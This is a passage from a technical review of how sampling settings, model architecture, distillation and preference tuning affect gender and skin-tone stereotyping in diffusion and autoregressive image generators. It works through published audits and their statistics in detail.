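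*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) represents pictures generated without a prompt as one broad, blurry cluster, because models generate poor pictures that way, and prompted pictures as several sharp clusters. Under these assumptions, guidance exaggerates the features that set each sharp cluster apart from the average. It also concentrates the output around one central picture, which the sampler would produce if its starting noise were zero everywhere.

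They tested this on FLUX-Klein-9B with prompts whose pictures split almost evenly between two types, such as a subject facing left or right. Each prompt used the same 512 samples of starting noise at every scale. As guidance rose, the type shown in the central picture became more common, though the other type never disappeared. (A start from exactly zero noise gave distorted pictures, so they removed only the coarse patterns from the noise.)

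If gender behaves like the direction a subject faces, images of a job that are half male and half female could shift towards whichever gender appears in the job's central picture. Under the toy formula, they would stay evenly split if the default were also even. Pfrommer and colleagues' examples don't include gender, so the shift remains a prediction.

### The "How I Met Your Bias" experiments

Two other settings belong to diffusion samplers: the number of steps and the amount of fresh noise that the sampler adds along the way. Roos and colleagues varied both, as well as guidance, and measured ρ, the share of images that match the stereotype. They used four test beds:

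| Training data | Stereotype | Share of matching training images | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST | Each digit has its own background colour | 90% to 99.5% | ρ rose with guidance, steps and added noise |
| Multi-Color MNIST | Each digit has one colour on the left and another on the right | 90% and 70%, or 99% and 90% | ρ rose with steps and added noise for both colours |
| BFFHQ, a set of face photographs | Young women and old men | 95% (99.5% in some captions) | ρ rose with guidance and, with one sampler, with steps |
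| LAION-5B, through Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Male lawyers | Unknown | ρ rose with steps |

The researchers trained their own small models on the first three datasets, so they could compare the output with the exact shares in the training data. For the digits, they identified the background colour from the pixels. For images of people, they used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to classify whether the person was male.

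On BFFHQ faces and a two-digit version of Biased MNIST, ρ was below its level in the training data at low guidance scales and few steps, and above it at high scales. The same trained network could therefore weaken or amplify the bias. BFFHQ's inconsistent captions make it hard to pinpoint the guidance scale at which ρ passed its training level for faces, but the upward trend doesn't depend on the captions.

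In the version with ten digits, strong guidance amplified the link between digit and colour for the digits 0 to 5, whose backgrounds were pure colours such as red and blue. It weakened the link for 6 to 9 and removed it completely for 9, even though 90% of the training images of 9 had a grey background. Grey was close to the model's default. Roos and colleagues explain that it is the average of all the colours, so guidance pushes pictures away from it. The result resembles that for the job whose share of men fell from 60% to 17%.

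**Number of steps.** On the ten digits, ρ was below the training level with few steps and above it with many. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, with the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased from 6 to 250. Women fell from about one lawyer in 20 to one in 77. Every figure comes from at least 673 usable pictures, so chance can't explain the drop. An image-quality score stopped improving early on, while the share of men kept rising. The skew grew stronger with more steps, but the share of men among lawyers in the training data is unknown, so we can't tell whether the model amplified the skew in its data.

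The number of sampling steps doesn't always affect the bias. In the standard DDPM sampler, changing the number of steps did not amplify the bias on faces. With DPM-Solver, a fast sampler that adds no noise, ρ on the digits was the same for any number of steps. In the small models, the step count affected the bias only if the sampler also added noise, whereas in Stable Diffusion it had an effect even without added noise.

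**Added noise.** Adding more noise raised ρ and led to more common images, although Roos and colleagues had expected rarer ones. Generation started at a noise level of 80 and ended near 0, and noise added above 40 or below 5 had almost no effect. In sample runs, the background colour became recognisable at a level of about 15. This fits the evidence from Biroli and colleagues that a picture's class becomes fixed partway through generation, since noise can only change the outcome around that point.

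The researchers suggest that most paths from noise to picture lead to the stereotype, so an image knocked off its path will probably land on a stereotyped one. This can't be the full explanation, because images can switch paths without changing the overall mix. Suppose that added noise turns 5% of the images that would have shown men into images of women, and 20% of those that would have shown women into images of men. In a batch of 80 men and 20 women, four images change in each direction and the mix stays the same. A sampler with exact noise estimates and very small steps preserves this balance. For added noise to raise ρ, the estimates or the step sizes must introduce an error that favours the majority, and the experiments don't identify that error.

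Roos and colleagues offer a similar guess for why taking few steps weakens the bias. They suggest that large steps cause numerical errors early on, which push some images towards rare outcomes, and that later steps turn those images into clean pictures. They also argue that a model's learned distribution is the one it produces with very many steps. If so, a sampler that takes few steps can make the model look less biased than it is.

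### Infinity and the missing autoregressive measurements

No published study seems to have varied the sampling settings of an autoregressive image model and counted which groups of people appeared in the images. The closest evidence is about the variety of images in general.

In *DiverseAR*, Yang, Lv and colleagues (2025) investigated why Infinity, the next-scale model that predicts each token as a string of bits, gives such similar pictures for the same prompt. Infinity's default settings are a guidance scale of 4, a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.97. With these settings, only about 10% of the bits at the first scale were random. For the rest, one value was so likely that top-p removed the other.

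By the formulas above, the three settings compound quickly. A bit might have a 61% chance of being 1 with the prompt and a 50% chance without it. Guidance raises its odds to the fourth power and temperature then squares them, bringing the probability to about 97%. Top-p discards the remaining 3%, so the bit is 1 in every picture. If a person's apparent gender depended on one such bit, a 61% majority would become 100%. It probably depends on many bits together, so the real effect could be weaker, but the first scales are also where next-scale models settle most of an image's content.

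As a remedy, Yang and colleagues raise the temperature at the early scales, by an amount that depends on the model's confidence, and choose the most likely bit at the late ones. They also generate several partial pictures and continue with the one in which the model is most confident. On 50 prompts with 50 pictures each, the visual difference between pictures of the same prompt (LPIPS) rose by about 20%, to a level comparable with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and LlamaGen. The GenEval score for following the prompt also improved. A fixed high temperature at every scale distorted the pictures.

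The low variety therefore came largely from Infinity's settings and its bit-by-bit predictions. LlamaGen is also autoregressive, but its pictures varied much more. Counting the men and women in pictures generated at several temperatures would show whether the restored variety extends to gender, and it would need no training.

In unified models, temperature can also affect any text the model writes before it draws. *SPAGBias* (2026), which studies gender bias in language models, describes a DeepSeek model that assigned almost equal probabilities to answers about a man and answers about a woman. A temperature near zero turned the tiny difference between them into a consistent preference. Most of the other models changed little.

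### Distillation makes a setting permanent

When developers distil a slow diffusion model that uses guidance into a faster one, the faster model learns the tilted distribution. In the toy case, a model distilled from pictures made at a guidance scale of 3 would draw men 98.5% of the time, and the user would have no guidance setting to turn down. Using few steps weakened the skew in Roos and colleagues' experiments, but it would not do so here, because the distilled model is trained to reproduce the many-step result directly.

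This follows from how distillation works, but no study appears to have compared each group's share before and after distillation. Preference tuning can narrow a model's output in a similarly lasting way. Song and colleagues found that reward training made Janus-Pro's token choices less random.

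## Measured stereotypes in autoregressive and diffusion models

Audits that test both kinds of model in the same way disagree about which is more stereotyped. In 2023 an autoregressive model did much better than two diffusion models, but in 2025 six newer systems, most of them autoregressive, did worse than a diffusion model. A 2026 benchmark placed one autoregressive model first for gender balance and another second to last.

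### minDALL-E against two diffusion models

In the 2023 version of their paper, Cho and colleagues compared three models. minDALL-E is an autoregressive model in the style of the original DALL-E, from the Korean company Kakao Brain. Karlo, from the same company, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 are diffusion models. The neutral prompts had the form "a person who works as a nurse" and covered 83 professions, with nine images for each. Gender and skin tone are scored here by mean absolute deviation from an even split:

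| | minDALL-E | Karlo | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | Autoregressive | Diffusion | Diffusion |
| Gender deviation (maximum 0.5) | 0.198 | 0.355 | 0.362 |
| Skin-tone deviation (maximum 0.18) | 0.169 | 0.171 | 0.170 |
| Women among all the images | 38% | 39% | 29% |

minDALL-E's advantage was confined to gender. All three models concentrated on one or two middle skin tones and rarely produced very light or very dark ones.

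The last row shows that the published gender scores must be averages of one score per profession. Pooling all 83 professions would have given much lower deviations, about 0.125, 0.11 and 0.21, and Karlo would have looked the fairest. Karlo made every engineer a man and every library assistant a woman, which cancels out in a pooled count. minDALL-E drew eight men and one woman as engineers, and five men and four women as library assistants.

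minDALL-E was no less stereotyped in how it dressed people. When the prompt named a gender, 39% of its men and 12% of its women wore suits. That gap of 27 percentage points compares with 16 for Stable Diffusion and 11 for Karlo. minDALL-E also had the widest gaps for skirts and ties, though the differences between models were small.

### What nine images can show

Nine images can't split evenly. The closest possible result is five to four, which already gives a deviation of 0.056, and chance often produces something more lopsided. For a model with perfectly even odds, the expected score is

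$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{k}{9}-\frac{1}{2}\right| = \frac{1}{2^9}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\left|\frac{k}{9}-\frac{1}{2}\right| \approx 0.137$$

where k is the number of women. A five-four split happens 49% of the time, six-three 33%, seven-two 14%, and anything more extreme 4%. Averaging over 83 professions doesn't remove this floor, because each deviation counts as positive whichever gender is ahead. It does make the average precise, to within about 0.01, so minDALL-E's score of 0.198 reflects a real skew.

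Chance adds less to a high score than to a low one. For example, a model that draws only men scores 0.5 whether it generates nine images or nine thousand. Whatever the mix of professions, minDALL-E's score of 0.198 implies a true average deviation of at most about 0.17, and Stable Diffusion's 0.362 implies at least 0.31. The small batches therefore made the models look more alike than they were, so they can't explain minDALL-E's lower score.

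### Other reasons for minDALL-E's low score

Blurred faces could account for much of the gap between minDALL-E's score and Stable Diffusion's, though probably not all of it. Stable Diffusion's images had the highest resolution in the comparison, at 512 by 512 pixels, and the discrete tokenisers of that period lost much of the detail in faces. If the labelling software had to guess at blurred faces, its errors would have pulled minDALL-E's score towards zero. It would have to mislabel about a quarter of the people to make a true deviation of 0.36 look like 0.17. BLIP-2 mislabelled 18% of one set of real photographs, and that error rate would reduce 0.36 to 0.23.

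**Training data.** According to Kakao Brain's release notes, minDALL-E was trained on 14 million image-text pairs from the Conceptual Captions collections, while Stable Diffusion's training set was drawn from about 5 billion pairs. Conceptual Captions replaces many people's names with "person". This produces gender-neutral captions for both men and women, whereas people writing captions tend to omit gender only when it is the expected one. The replacement may therefore have made minDALL-E's output less stereotyped for prompts that begin "a person who works as", though nobody appears to have tested this.

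minDALL-E processes the prompt in the same transformer that predicts the image tokens. Both diffusion models encode the prompt with CLIP, whose embeddings already link occupations to genders.

The models ran at different sampling settings. When Kim and colleagues varied only the guidance scale of FLUX.2, the share of women shown in an occupation changed by an average of 15.9 percentage points, about the same as the 16-point gap between minDALL-E and Stable Diffusion.

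*Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) tested 26 models on 12 aspects of performance, including bias in gender and skin tone, and singled out minDALL-E as one of the two strongest on bias and toxicity. The other was Safe Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that uses an extra form of guidance to avoid offensive images. Because this was a second test of minDALL-E, and some of the prompts came from Cho and colleagues, the apparent confirmation of the earlier result is not evidence about autoregressive models in general.

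### Six unified models against one Stable Diffusion

Liu and colleagues reached the opposite result in February 2025. They gave six unified multimodal models 50 prompts of the form "a photo of the face of a nurse, a person", generated 160 images for each, and listed Stable Diffusion for comparison. The scores are representation disparities:

| Model | How it generates images | Gender (maximum 1) | Race (maximum 0.5) |
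|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Diffusion | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | Next token | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| TokenFlow | Next token | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Show-o | Masked prediction | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Janus | Next token | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| VILA-U | Next token | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Janus-Pro | Next token | 0.90 | 0.48 |

On average, the more common gender made up about 84% of Stable Diffusion's images for an occupation and 95% of Janus-Pro's. The results for race are less clear, since Emu3 tied with Stable Diffusion and Janus was only 0.01 higher.

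The scores in the Stable Diffusion row are almost certainly reused from earlier work. Shen and colleagues published exactly the same scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2023: 0.67 for gender, 0.42 for race and 0.21 for the two combined. Liu and colleagues took the prompts, classifier and bias score from that paper. They report image quality for all six unified models but not for Stable Diffusion, and they don't say where its row comes from.

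If they copied the row, the sample size and sampling settings differed too. Shen and colleagues used 60 images per prompt to measure gender, but the sample size makes little difference for a skew this large. They also used only about 20 sampling steps. More steps might have raised the score a little, but for it to go from 0.67 to Emu3's 0.83, the majority's share would have to rise by 8 percentage points, twice what Roos and colleagues saw between 6 and 250 steps. The choice of occupations is also unlikely to explain the gap. Scores varied widely between occupations (a standard deviation of 0.29), but the average over 50 of them has a standard error of only 0.04.

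The larger weakness is that a single model from 2022 represents all diffusion models. Doubling the gender deviations from the earlier audit puts both audits on the same scale. On that scale, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 0.72 in the earlier audit and version 1.5 scores 0.67 in the later one, a small change given the different prompts and classifiers. minDALL-E scores 0.40, while the five next-token models score between 0.83 and 0.90. The reversal therefore happened because the autoregressive models changed. Predicting image tokens can't fully explain the high scores, because minDALL-E does that too.

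Show-o's result supports the same conclusion. It writes text one token at a time but generates images by masked prediction, which its developers describe as a form of discrete diffusion. Its image generation is therefore not autoregressive in the usual sense, but its score falls in the middle of the unified models' scores. All six handle both language and images in a single model.

### The component audit of VILA-U

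To find out where the bias comes from, Liu and colleagues separately examined VILA-U's image tokeniser and the language model that predicts the tokens.

The researchers tested the tokeniser with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts one property from a network's internal vectors. They passed a balanced set of real faces through the encoder and trained the probe to recognise each person's gender from the resulting vectors. The probe was highly accurate, though the paper gives no figure. The decoder also followed explicit requests, since a prompt for an "Asian professor" nearly always produced an Asian person. The researchers concluded that the tokeniser preserves gender and race and is unlikely to be the source of the bias.

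For the language model, they collected the image tokens generated from a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a professor", and from versions that named a group. They compared the token distributions P and Q using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two are identical:

$$D_{\text{JS}}(P\|Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P\|M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(Q\|M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

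D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The tokens from the neutral prompt were closest to those from the prompt naming the group that appeared most often in the neutral prompt's images. For example, if most images of firefighters showed men, the tokens for "firefighter" resembled those for "male firefighter".

The comparison supports the narrow conclusion that the tokens already specify a man before the decoder turns them into pixels. Otherwise, it largely repeats the count of men and women in the images. Suppose a token appears in 80% of images of male firefighters and 20% of images of female ones. If 95% of the neutral images show men, the token appears in 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% = 77% of them. This figure is closer to 80% than to 20% because most of the neutral images show men, whatever caused that skew.

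The conclusion that the bias comes from the language model also nearly follows from VILA-U's design. The prompt goes to the language model and not to the tokeniser, so only the language model can connect "firefighter" with men. But this language model also learned from pictures, so the stereotype need not have come from text. A similar audit of Stable Diffusion would trace the stereotype to the text encoder and denoising network, not the autoencoder. Neither result would show that autoregression or diffusion itself causes the bias.

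Liu and colleagues also compared the models' images with their answers to questions about gender. They showed each model an empty image and asked for the gender of someone in a given occupation, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. Most models still favoured one gender. Janus often gave no gender, yet its gender disparity in image generation was 0.87. Training VILA-U to recognise people in a balanced set of images lowered its disparity in generation only from 0.89 to 0.83. A model's cautious answers about gender are therefore a poor guide to its images. Tuning a model to decline a question may not change how it generates image tokens.

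### Ten generators on the same prompts

The widest direct comparison is the IRIS benchmark from Zhao and colleagues. They gave ten models the prompt "a photo of a nurse" and its equivalents for 51 other roles, with 160 images each and every model at its default settings. Seven are unified models. LlamaGen, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev are dedicated image generators. Disparities run from 0 to 1 for both attributes:

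| Model | How it generates images | Unified | Gender | Skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen | Next token | No | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Diffusion | No | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Diffusion | No | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Bagel | Hybrid | Yes | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Show-o | Masked prediction | Yes | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| UniWorld-V1 | Hybrid | Yes | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Janus-Pro | Next token | Yes | 0.89 | 0.79 |
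| Harmon | Hybrid | Yes | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| VILA-U | Next token | Yes | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| BLIP3-o | Hybrid | Yes | 0.98 | 0.87 |

Show-o, Janus-Pro and VILA-U also appear in the earlier table, and each scores within about 0.05 of its previous result, even though the two audits used different prompts, occupations and classifiers. Their large skews are therefore solid findings, but their ranking is not, because Janus-Pro was the worst of the three in one audit and VILA-U was the worst in the other.

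Knowing how a model generates images is little help in predicting its gender score. The three next-token models average 0.80 and the two diffusion models 0.66, a gap of 0.14. The differences within each group are larger, at up to 0.37 among the next-token models and 0.15 between the diffusion models. LlamaGen, a next-token model, has almost the same score as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a diffusion model.

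Knowing whether a model is unified is much more useful for predicting its disparities. The three dedicated generators have the lowest disparities for gender, skin tone and age. If the gender ranking were random, these three would have a 1 in 120 chance of taking the first three places. The average gender disparity is 0.63 for the dedicated models and 0.87 for the unified ones. The division is less sharp than these averages suggest, because FLUX.1-dev, a dedicated model, and Bagel, a unified one, are only 0.01 apart.

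Zhao and colleagues also compared purely autoregressive unified models with hybrids and found no significant difference (p = 0.76). With two models in one group and five in the other, only a very large difference could have been significant. The overall scores also combine image generation with image understanding. The grouping is doubtful too, because the researchers count VILA-U as a hybrid, although Liu and colleagues describe it as predicting image tokens one after another. They count Harmon as purely autoregressive, although its MAR decoder produces each patch by diffusion. Swapping these two models puts Janus-Pro (0.89) and VILA-U (0.94) in the pure group, and the hybrids then range from 0.75 to 0.98. This corrected grouping shows no clear difference, but the test can't show that the two designs are equally biased.

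### Could poor images explain LlamaGen's score?

LlamaGen and minDALL-E, the two autoregressive models with low gender scores, also produce fairly crude images by current standards. If the software mislabelled the gender of many people in LlamaGen's images, the model's true disparity would be higher than 0.58. It would be as high as Janus-Pro's only if the software got the gender wrong in about 17% of the images.

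Zhao and colleagues' data make that unlikely. People checked the classifier's labels on 720 generated images, about 72 from each model, and found eight gender errors. Even if all eight had been on LlamaGen's images, the error rate for that model would have been 11%, and its corrected disparity would be about 0.74, the same as FLUX.1-dev's. However, the sample had to contain equal numbers of men and women, so it probably left out images in which even a person couldn't tell the gender, which weakens this argument.

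A different test compared how often each model produced the requested person when the prompt matched one of the model's ten strongest stereotypes and when it went against one. LlamaGen did badly, with a success rate 55 percentage points lower on prompts that went against the stereotype. The drop was 48 points for both diffusion models, 20 for Janus-Pro and only 7 for BLIP3-o, which had the most skewed defaults. Across the ten models, those with more skewed defaults tended to have smaller drops (a rank correlation of −0.67).

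LlamaGen is therefore more likely than BLIP3-o to produce a man when a user types "a nurse", but BLIP3-o may give better results for "an older male nurse". Unified models may follow instructions more closely, whether or not the instructions fit a stereotype. The test can't separate this from bias, because a model that often ignores the requested age, gender or skin tone fails mainly when the request differs from its default.

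### What else sets the unified models apart

The dedicated generators all encode the prompt with CLIP, T5 or both, whereas the unified models use a language model. Park and colleagues found the same split in bias when comparing only diffusion models. Together, these results make the language model a plausible cause of the difference. They also mean that the scores of 0.59 to 0.74 for diffusion models in these audits aren't typical of all diffusion models, because the only audited models with a language-model encoder were the unified systems.

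UniWorld-V1 allows a closer comparison because it generates its images with FLUX.1-dev, placing a vision-language model in front of it, according to its developers' 2025 paper. Its gender disparity is 0.81, against 0.74 for FLUX.1-dev alone, and its disparities for skin tone and age are also slightly higher. Both systems start from the same diffusion generator, so the increase must come from the vision-language model or from the further training that joined the two parts. The increase is only about a third of the average gap between unified and dedicated models.

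Model size explains little of the difference in measured stereotyping. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has about 8 billion parameters and LlamaGen has less than 1 billion, yet their scores are almost equal. Among the unified models, Harmon has 1.5 billion parameters and Bagel uses 7 billion at a time, but Harmon is more skewed. Show-o is smaller than both, and its skew falls between theirs.

Training data and later tuning are harder to rule out. Janus-Pro, for example, was trained partly on synthetic images. Developers also choose default settings for image quality, and the guidance scale that suits one model may exaggerate stereotypes more than the scale that suits another. Testing every model without guidance would have removed at least this difference, but none of the audits reports those scores for all its models.

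### Does bias snowball during autoregressive generation?

Zhao and colleagues claim that the autoregressive mechanism is the main source of bias amplification in Harmon, a model whose decoder produces an image over a series of steps. After each step, they used a linear probe to score the unfinished image on a scale from female to male. The gender signal grew rapidly within the first ten steps, which they call a "snowball effect."

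Any generator, biased or not, would produce a rising gender signal. Suppose a man scores +1 and a woman −1, and a model that does not amplify bias draws men 80% of the time. The average score climbs from about 0, before anything is visible, to 0.6 in the finished images. A diffusion model would produce a similar curve.

To show amplification, the researchers would need to compare the final share of men with the share in Harmon's training images, or complete each unfinished image many times and check whether the average odds of a man rise from one step to the next. The Harmon result still gives a rough idea of timing. It suggests that this kind of decoder settles a person's gender early, as diffusion models and next-scale models seem to do with an image's main content.

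The researchers attribute the bias in BLIP3-o to a different cause. In this model, a language model plans the image and passes its plan through a connecting layer to a diffusion decoder. They measured how far the vector for "a doctor" lies from the vectors for "a male doctor" and "a female doctor". The female version was 7% farther away than the male one before the connecting layer and 49% farther away after it. The ratio of the female distance to the male distance increased for all ten occupations they tested, by factors of 1.11 to 1.79.

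This makes the connecting layer a plausible source of the bias. But the researchers measured distances between vectors and assumed that those distances affect how many women appear in the images. They also rule out the diffusion decoder because diffusion models did fairly well elsewhere in the benchmark, but those models were FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, not the decoder inside BLIP3-o. A direct test would be to replace the vector for "a doctor" with a more balanced one after the connecting layer, then count the women in the resulting images.

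BLIP3-o also produced almost identical plans for differently worded prompts for a male doctor, with an average similarity of 0.97. The researchers take this as a sign that the language model is insensitive to nuance and defaults to one stereotyped plan. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompts all described the same thing and should produce similar plans. Similar plans for "a doctor" and "a male doctor" would be more worrying.

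### Training different generators on the same images

In all these audits, the models learned from different images. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) removed that difference in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* by training their own models. They compared diffusion models with BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN produces an image from random noise in a single pass, and is trained to make images that a second network mistakes for real ones.

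The models worked directly on pixels, with no text encoder, prompts or guidance, so any change in the mix of people or clothes must come from how the generator learned or sampled. The study used CelebA, which contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities labelled for 40 features such as hair colour, gender and earrings. It also used a set of clothing photographs from DeepFashion, labelled for 26 features.

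The researchers generated 10,000 images from each saved version of a model and used a classifier to label every feature. For a feature C, the bias shift is the change in its frequency between real and generated images:

$$B_{\text{shift}}(C) = \left|P_{\text{generated}}(C) - P_{\text{real}}(C)\right|$$

The same classifier labelled the real and generated images, which cancels part of its error. The real images came from a validation set that neither the generator nor the classifier had trained on.

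The diffusion models closely matched most feature frequencies in their training data. For features that are mostly either present or absent, the smallest average shift was 0.71 percentage points on CelebA and 0.98 on DeepFashion. For features that vary along a spectrum, the smallest average shifts were 3.25 and 4.73 points, respectively. These figures count shifts in either direction, so they include both weakened and amplified skews.

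Much of the difference between the two kinds of feature comes from the classifier's cut-off. Nose shape varies by degree, and many noses are close to the cut-off for "pointy". If 10% of people are just below it, making every nose slightly pointier raises the share classified as pointy by 10 percentage points, compared with 1 point if only 1% are that close. Skin tone and apparent age also vary by degree, so an audit that sorts them into two or three groups may report a large demographic difference between models when one of them only renders faces slightly lighter or younger.

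BigGAN had larger shifts than the best diffusion model on CelebA, even though the two scored about the same on a combined measure of quality, variety and originality. The kind of generator can therefore affect how faithfully a model copies its data. Size also mattered, as a smaller diffusion model produced slightly worse images than the largest one but had much larger shifts. An auditor who compares a small model of one kind with a large model of another could easily mistake an effect of size for an effect of design.

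This result doesn't carry over to autoregressive models, whose training objective is closer to a diffusion model's than to a GAN's.

### Memorisation and coverage

A generator could match the frequencies in its training data by reproducing the training images. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the generated images were more similar to the training images than to real images the model had never seen. They found no severe memorisation in the diffusion models. The small shifts are therefore evidence that the models learned the proportions.

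They also found that shifts didn't reliably shrink as image quality improved. On DeepFashion, image quality improved throughout training, but the average shift stopped falling after about 200,000 steps and then rose slightly. Measures of variety can't replace counting either, because they mostly record coverage, meaning whether each kind of image appears at all. If a quarter of the engineers in a model's training data are women and the model draws one woman for every 99 men, it covers both groups but gets the proportions badly wrong.

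The same limitation applies to comparisons on ImageNet. DiT, VAR and LlamaGen all have versions trained on it, so diffusion and autoregressive models have already learned from the same images, and their FID scores are close. Those scores show that both types of model can produce good and varied images from identical data, but not whether each kind of image appears as often as it should.

Zhang and colleagues' method would work for this comparison with few changes. A researcher could train an autoregressive model and a diffusion model of equal size on CelebA, using the same compressor for both, and sample from each without guidance or a lowered temperature. The samples would have to be large, because chance typically moves a share near 50% by half a percentage point with 10,000 images and by about four points with 160. A difference as small as the shifts that Zhang and colleagues measured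 for clear-cut features would be too small to detect in any single occupation in the audits described above.

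## Preference tuning, prompt rewriting and audits of commercial systems

Before release, developers usually train an image generator further on human preferences, and many add a language model to rewrite users' prompts. Both steps work with either kind of generator. They can shift the demographics of the people pictured by more than the differences between autoregressive and diffusion models in the audits above.

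### How preference tuning works

Preference tuning usually has three stages:

1. People see several images for the same prompt and choose or rank them.
2. Developers train a reward model on these choices. It takes an image and a prompt and predicts how much people would like the result. PickScore, ImageReward and HPS (Human Preference Score) are well-known examples.
3. The generator makes new images, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring images more likely.

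Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MAR-GRPO*, describe a common version of the third stage, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The generator makes a group of images for one prompt. Each image's score R_i then becomes an advantage, which measures how far the score lies from the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training raises the probability of images with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Suppose the reward model gives three images of men a score of 0.30 each and one image of a woman 0.26. The advantages are +0.58 for each man and −1.73 for the woman. A gap of 0.0004 instead of 0.04 would produce the same advantages, because the formula divides by the spread of the scores. A small bias in the reward model can therefore have a large effect when the images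 are otherwise about equally good.

An autoregressive model calculates the probability of an image by multiplying its token probabilities, while a diffusion model multiplies the probabilities of its denoising steps. Ma and colleagues list GRPO methods for both kinds of model and one for MAR-style hybrids. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the generator on pairs of preferred and rejected images, without a reward model.

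If training with such a penalty ran to its ideal end point, the tuned model's distribution would be

$$p_{\text{tuned}}(x\mid c) \propto p(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,c)}{\beta}\right)$$

where β is the strength of the penalty. Take a model that draws men 80% of the time for some job, which is odds of 4 to 1. If pictures of men score higher by β, the odds rise by a factor of 2.7 and the share of men becomes 92%. If they score higher by 3β, it becomes 99%. If pictures of women score higher by 3β, it falls to 17%. Real training stops short of this point, but the formula is the same for tokens and for denoising. The reward model decides which way the mix moves.

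### What reward models score highly

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. Participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Among the real faces, participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, even when asked to judge only image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the ranking may have influenced the ratings.

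The researchers then simulated a leaderboard from these votes. Attractive AI-generated faces beat less attractive real ones by 124 Elo points, equivalent to winning 67% of votes. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points. The researchers chose these match-ups deliberately, so the results show that a leaderboard could be distorted but don't measure how distorted Arena is.

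Reward models pick up the same tendency. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial features one at a time and scored the results. For four of the five preference-trained models, scores correlated most strongly with "attractive" (0.49 to 0.68). CLIP, which was trained on captions rather than preferences, didn't show this pattern.

A reward for attractiveness can easily favor particular groups. When Luo and colleagues gave five diffusion models the prompt "an attractive person", 65–90% of the pictures showed women, 79–100% showed White people, and at least 99% showed young people.

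In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on sets of matched images that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". For occupations, reward models tended to score images higher when the person's gender matched that of most workers in the job. Tuning a generator on such scores would strengthen stereotypes even if the generator had reproduced its training data perfectly. Part of the problem lies in the human choices that reward models learn from. *From Preferences to Prejudice*, a 2025 study of video generators, found gender and racial preferences in the datasets behind HPS and PickScore.

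### How the mix changes

The largest measured shifts come from ReNO, which leaves the generator's weights unchanged and adjusts the starting noise until the picture gets a higher score from a reward model. Abdel Magid and colleagues applied it to three fast diffusion models. They first searched for noise that made a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor", produce a person of a chosen race and gender, then adjusted that noise to raise the score. White people nearly always stayed White in the final pictures, while 89.2% of non-White people became White with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP.

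The reward seems responsible for much of the shift, because when the researchers reversed the objective and lowered the score, non-White people mostly kept their apparent race. If the noise found by the search were fragile, lowering the score would also have returned the pictures to the model's White default. The exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the shift, because the race labels came from CLIP, which was also one of the reward models and the starting point for HPS.

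The direction of the gender shift varied between tests. With ImageReward, more than 39% of the women in the occupation pictures became men. Mannering and colleagues ran ReNO with HPSv2.1 on 300 pictures of faces, and 61 changed from male to female while 3 changed from female to male. The tests used different reward models and prompts, and their results show that preference tuning doesn't consistently favour either gender.

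Optimizing for a reward can also make pictures contradict the prompt. For "a photo of an unattractive face", it raised the average predicted attractiveness of PixArt-α's pictures from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. It can also change how people look without changing who appears. Optimizing for PickScore raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, according to Abdel Magid and colleagues.

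ReNO optimizes one image at a time, so it can exaggerate the effect of tuning a whole model. Mannering and colleagues also tuned two diffusion models in the ordinary way, Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 and a smaller face generator with PickScore. After three passes through the training data, the faces were noticeably younger and more often female.

Preference tuning tends to reduce variety in general. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a diffusion model tuned with standard DPO produced increasingly similar pictures as training continued. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) attributes such loss of variety to reward models that give higher scores to particular styles, compositions and colours. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) instead uses similar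 training to reward variety in race and gender.

Ma and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO became unstable on hybrid models and made their images increasingly alike. Freezing the diffusion part and tuning only the autoregressive part worked better. Different noise samples for the same autoregressive output gave images with nearly the same structure, so in this design tuning probably changes who appears mainly through the autoregressive part, although Ma and colleagues didn't count how often different groups of people appeared.

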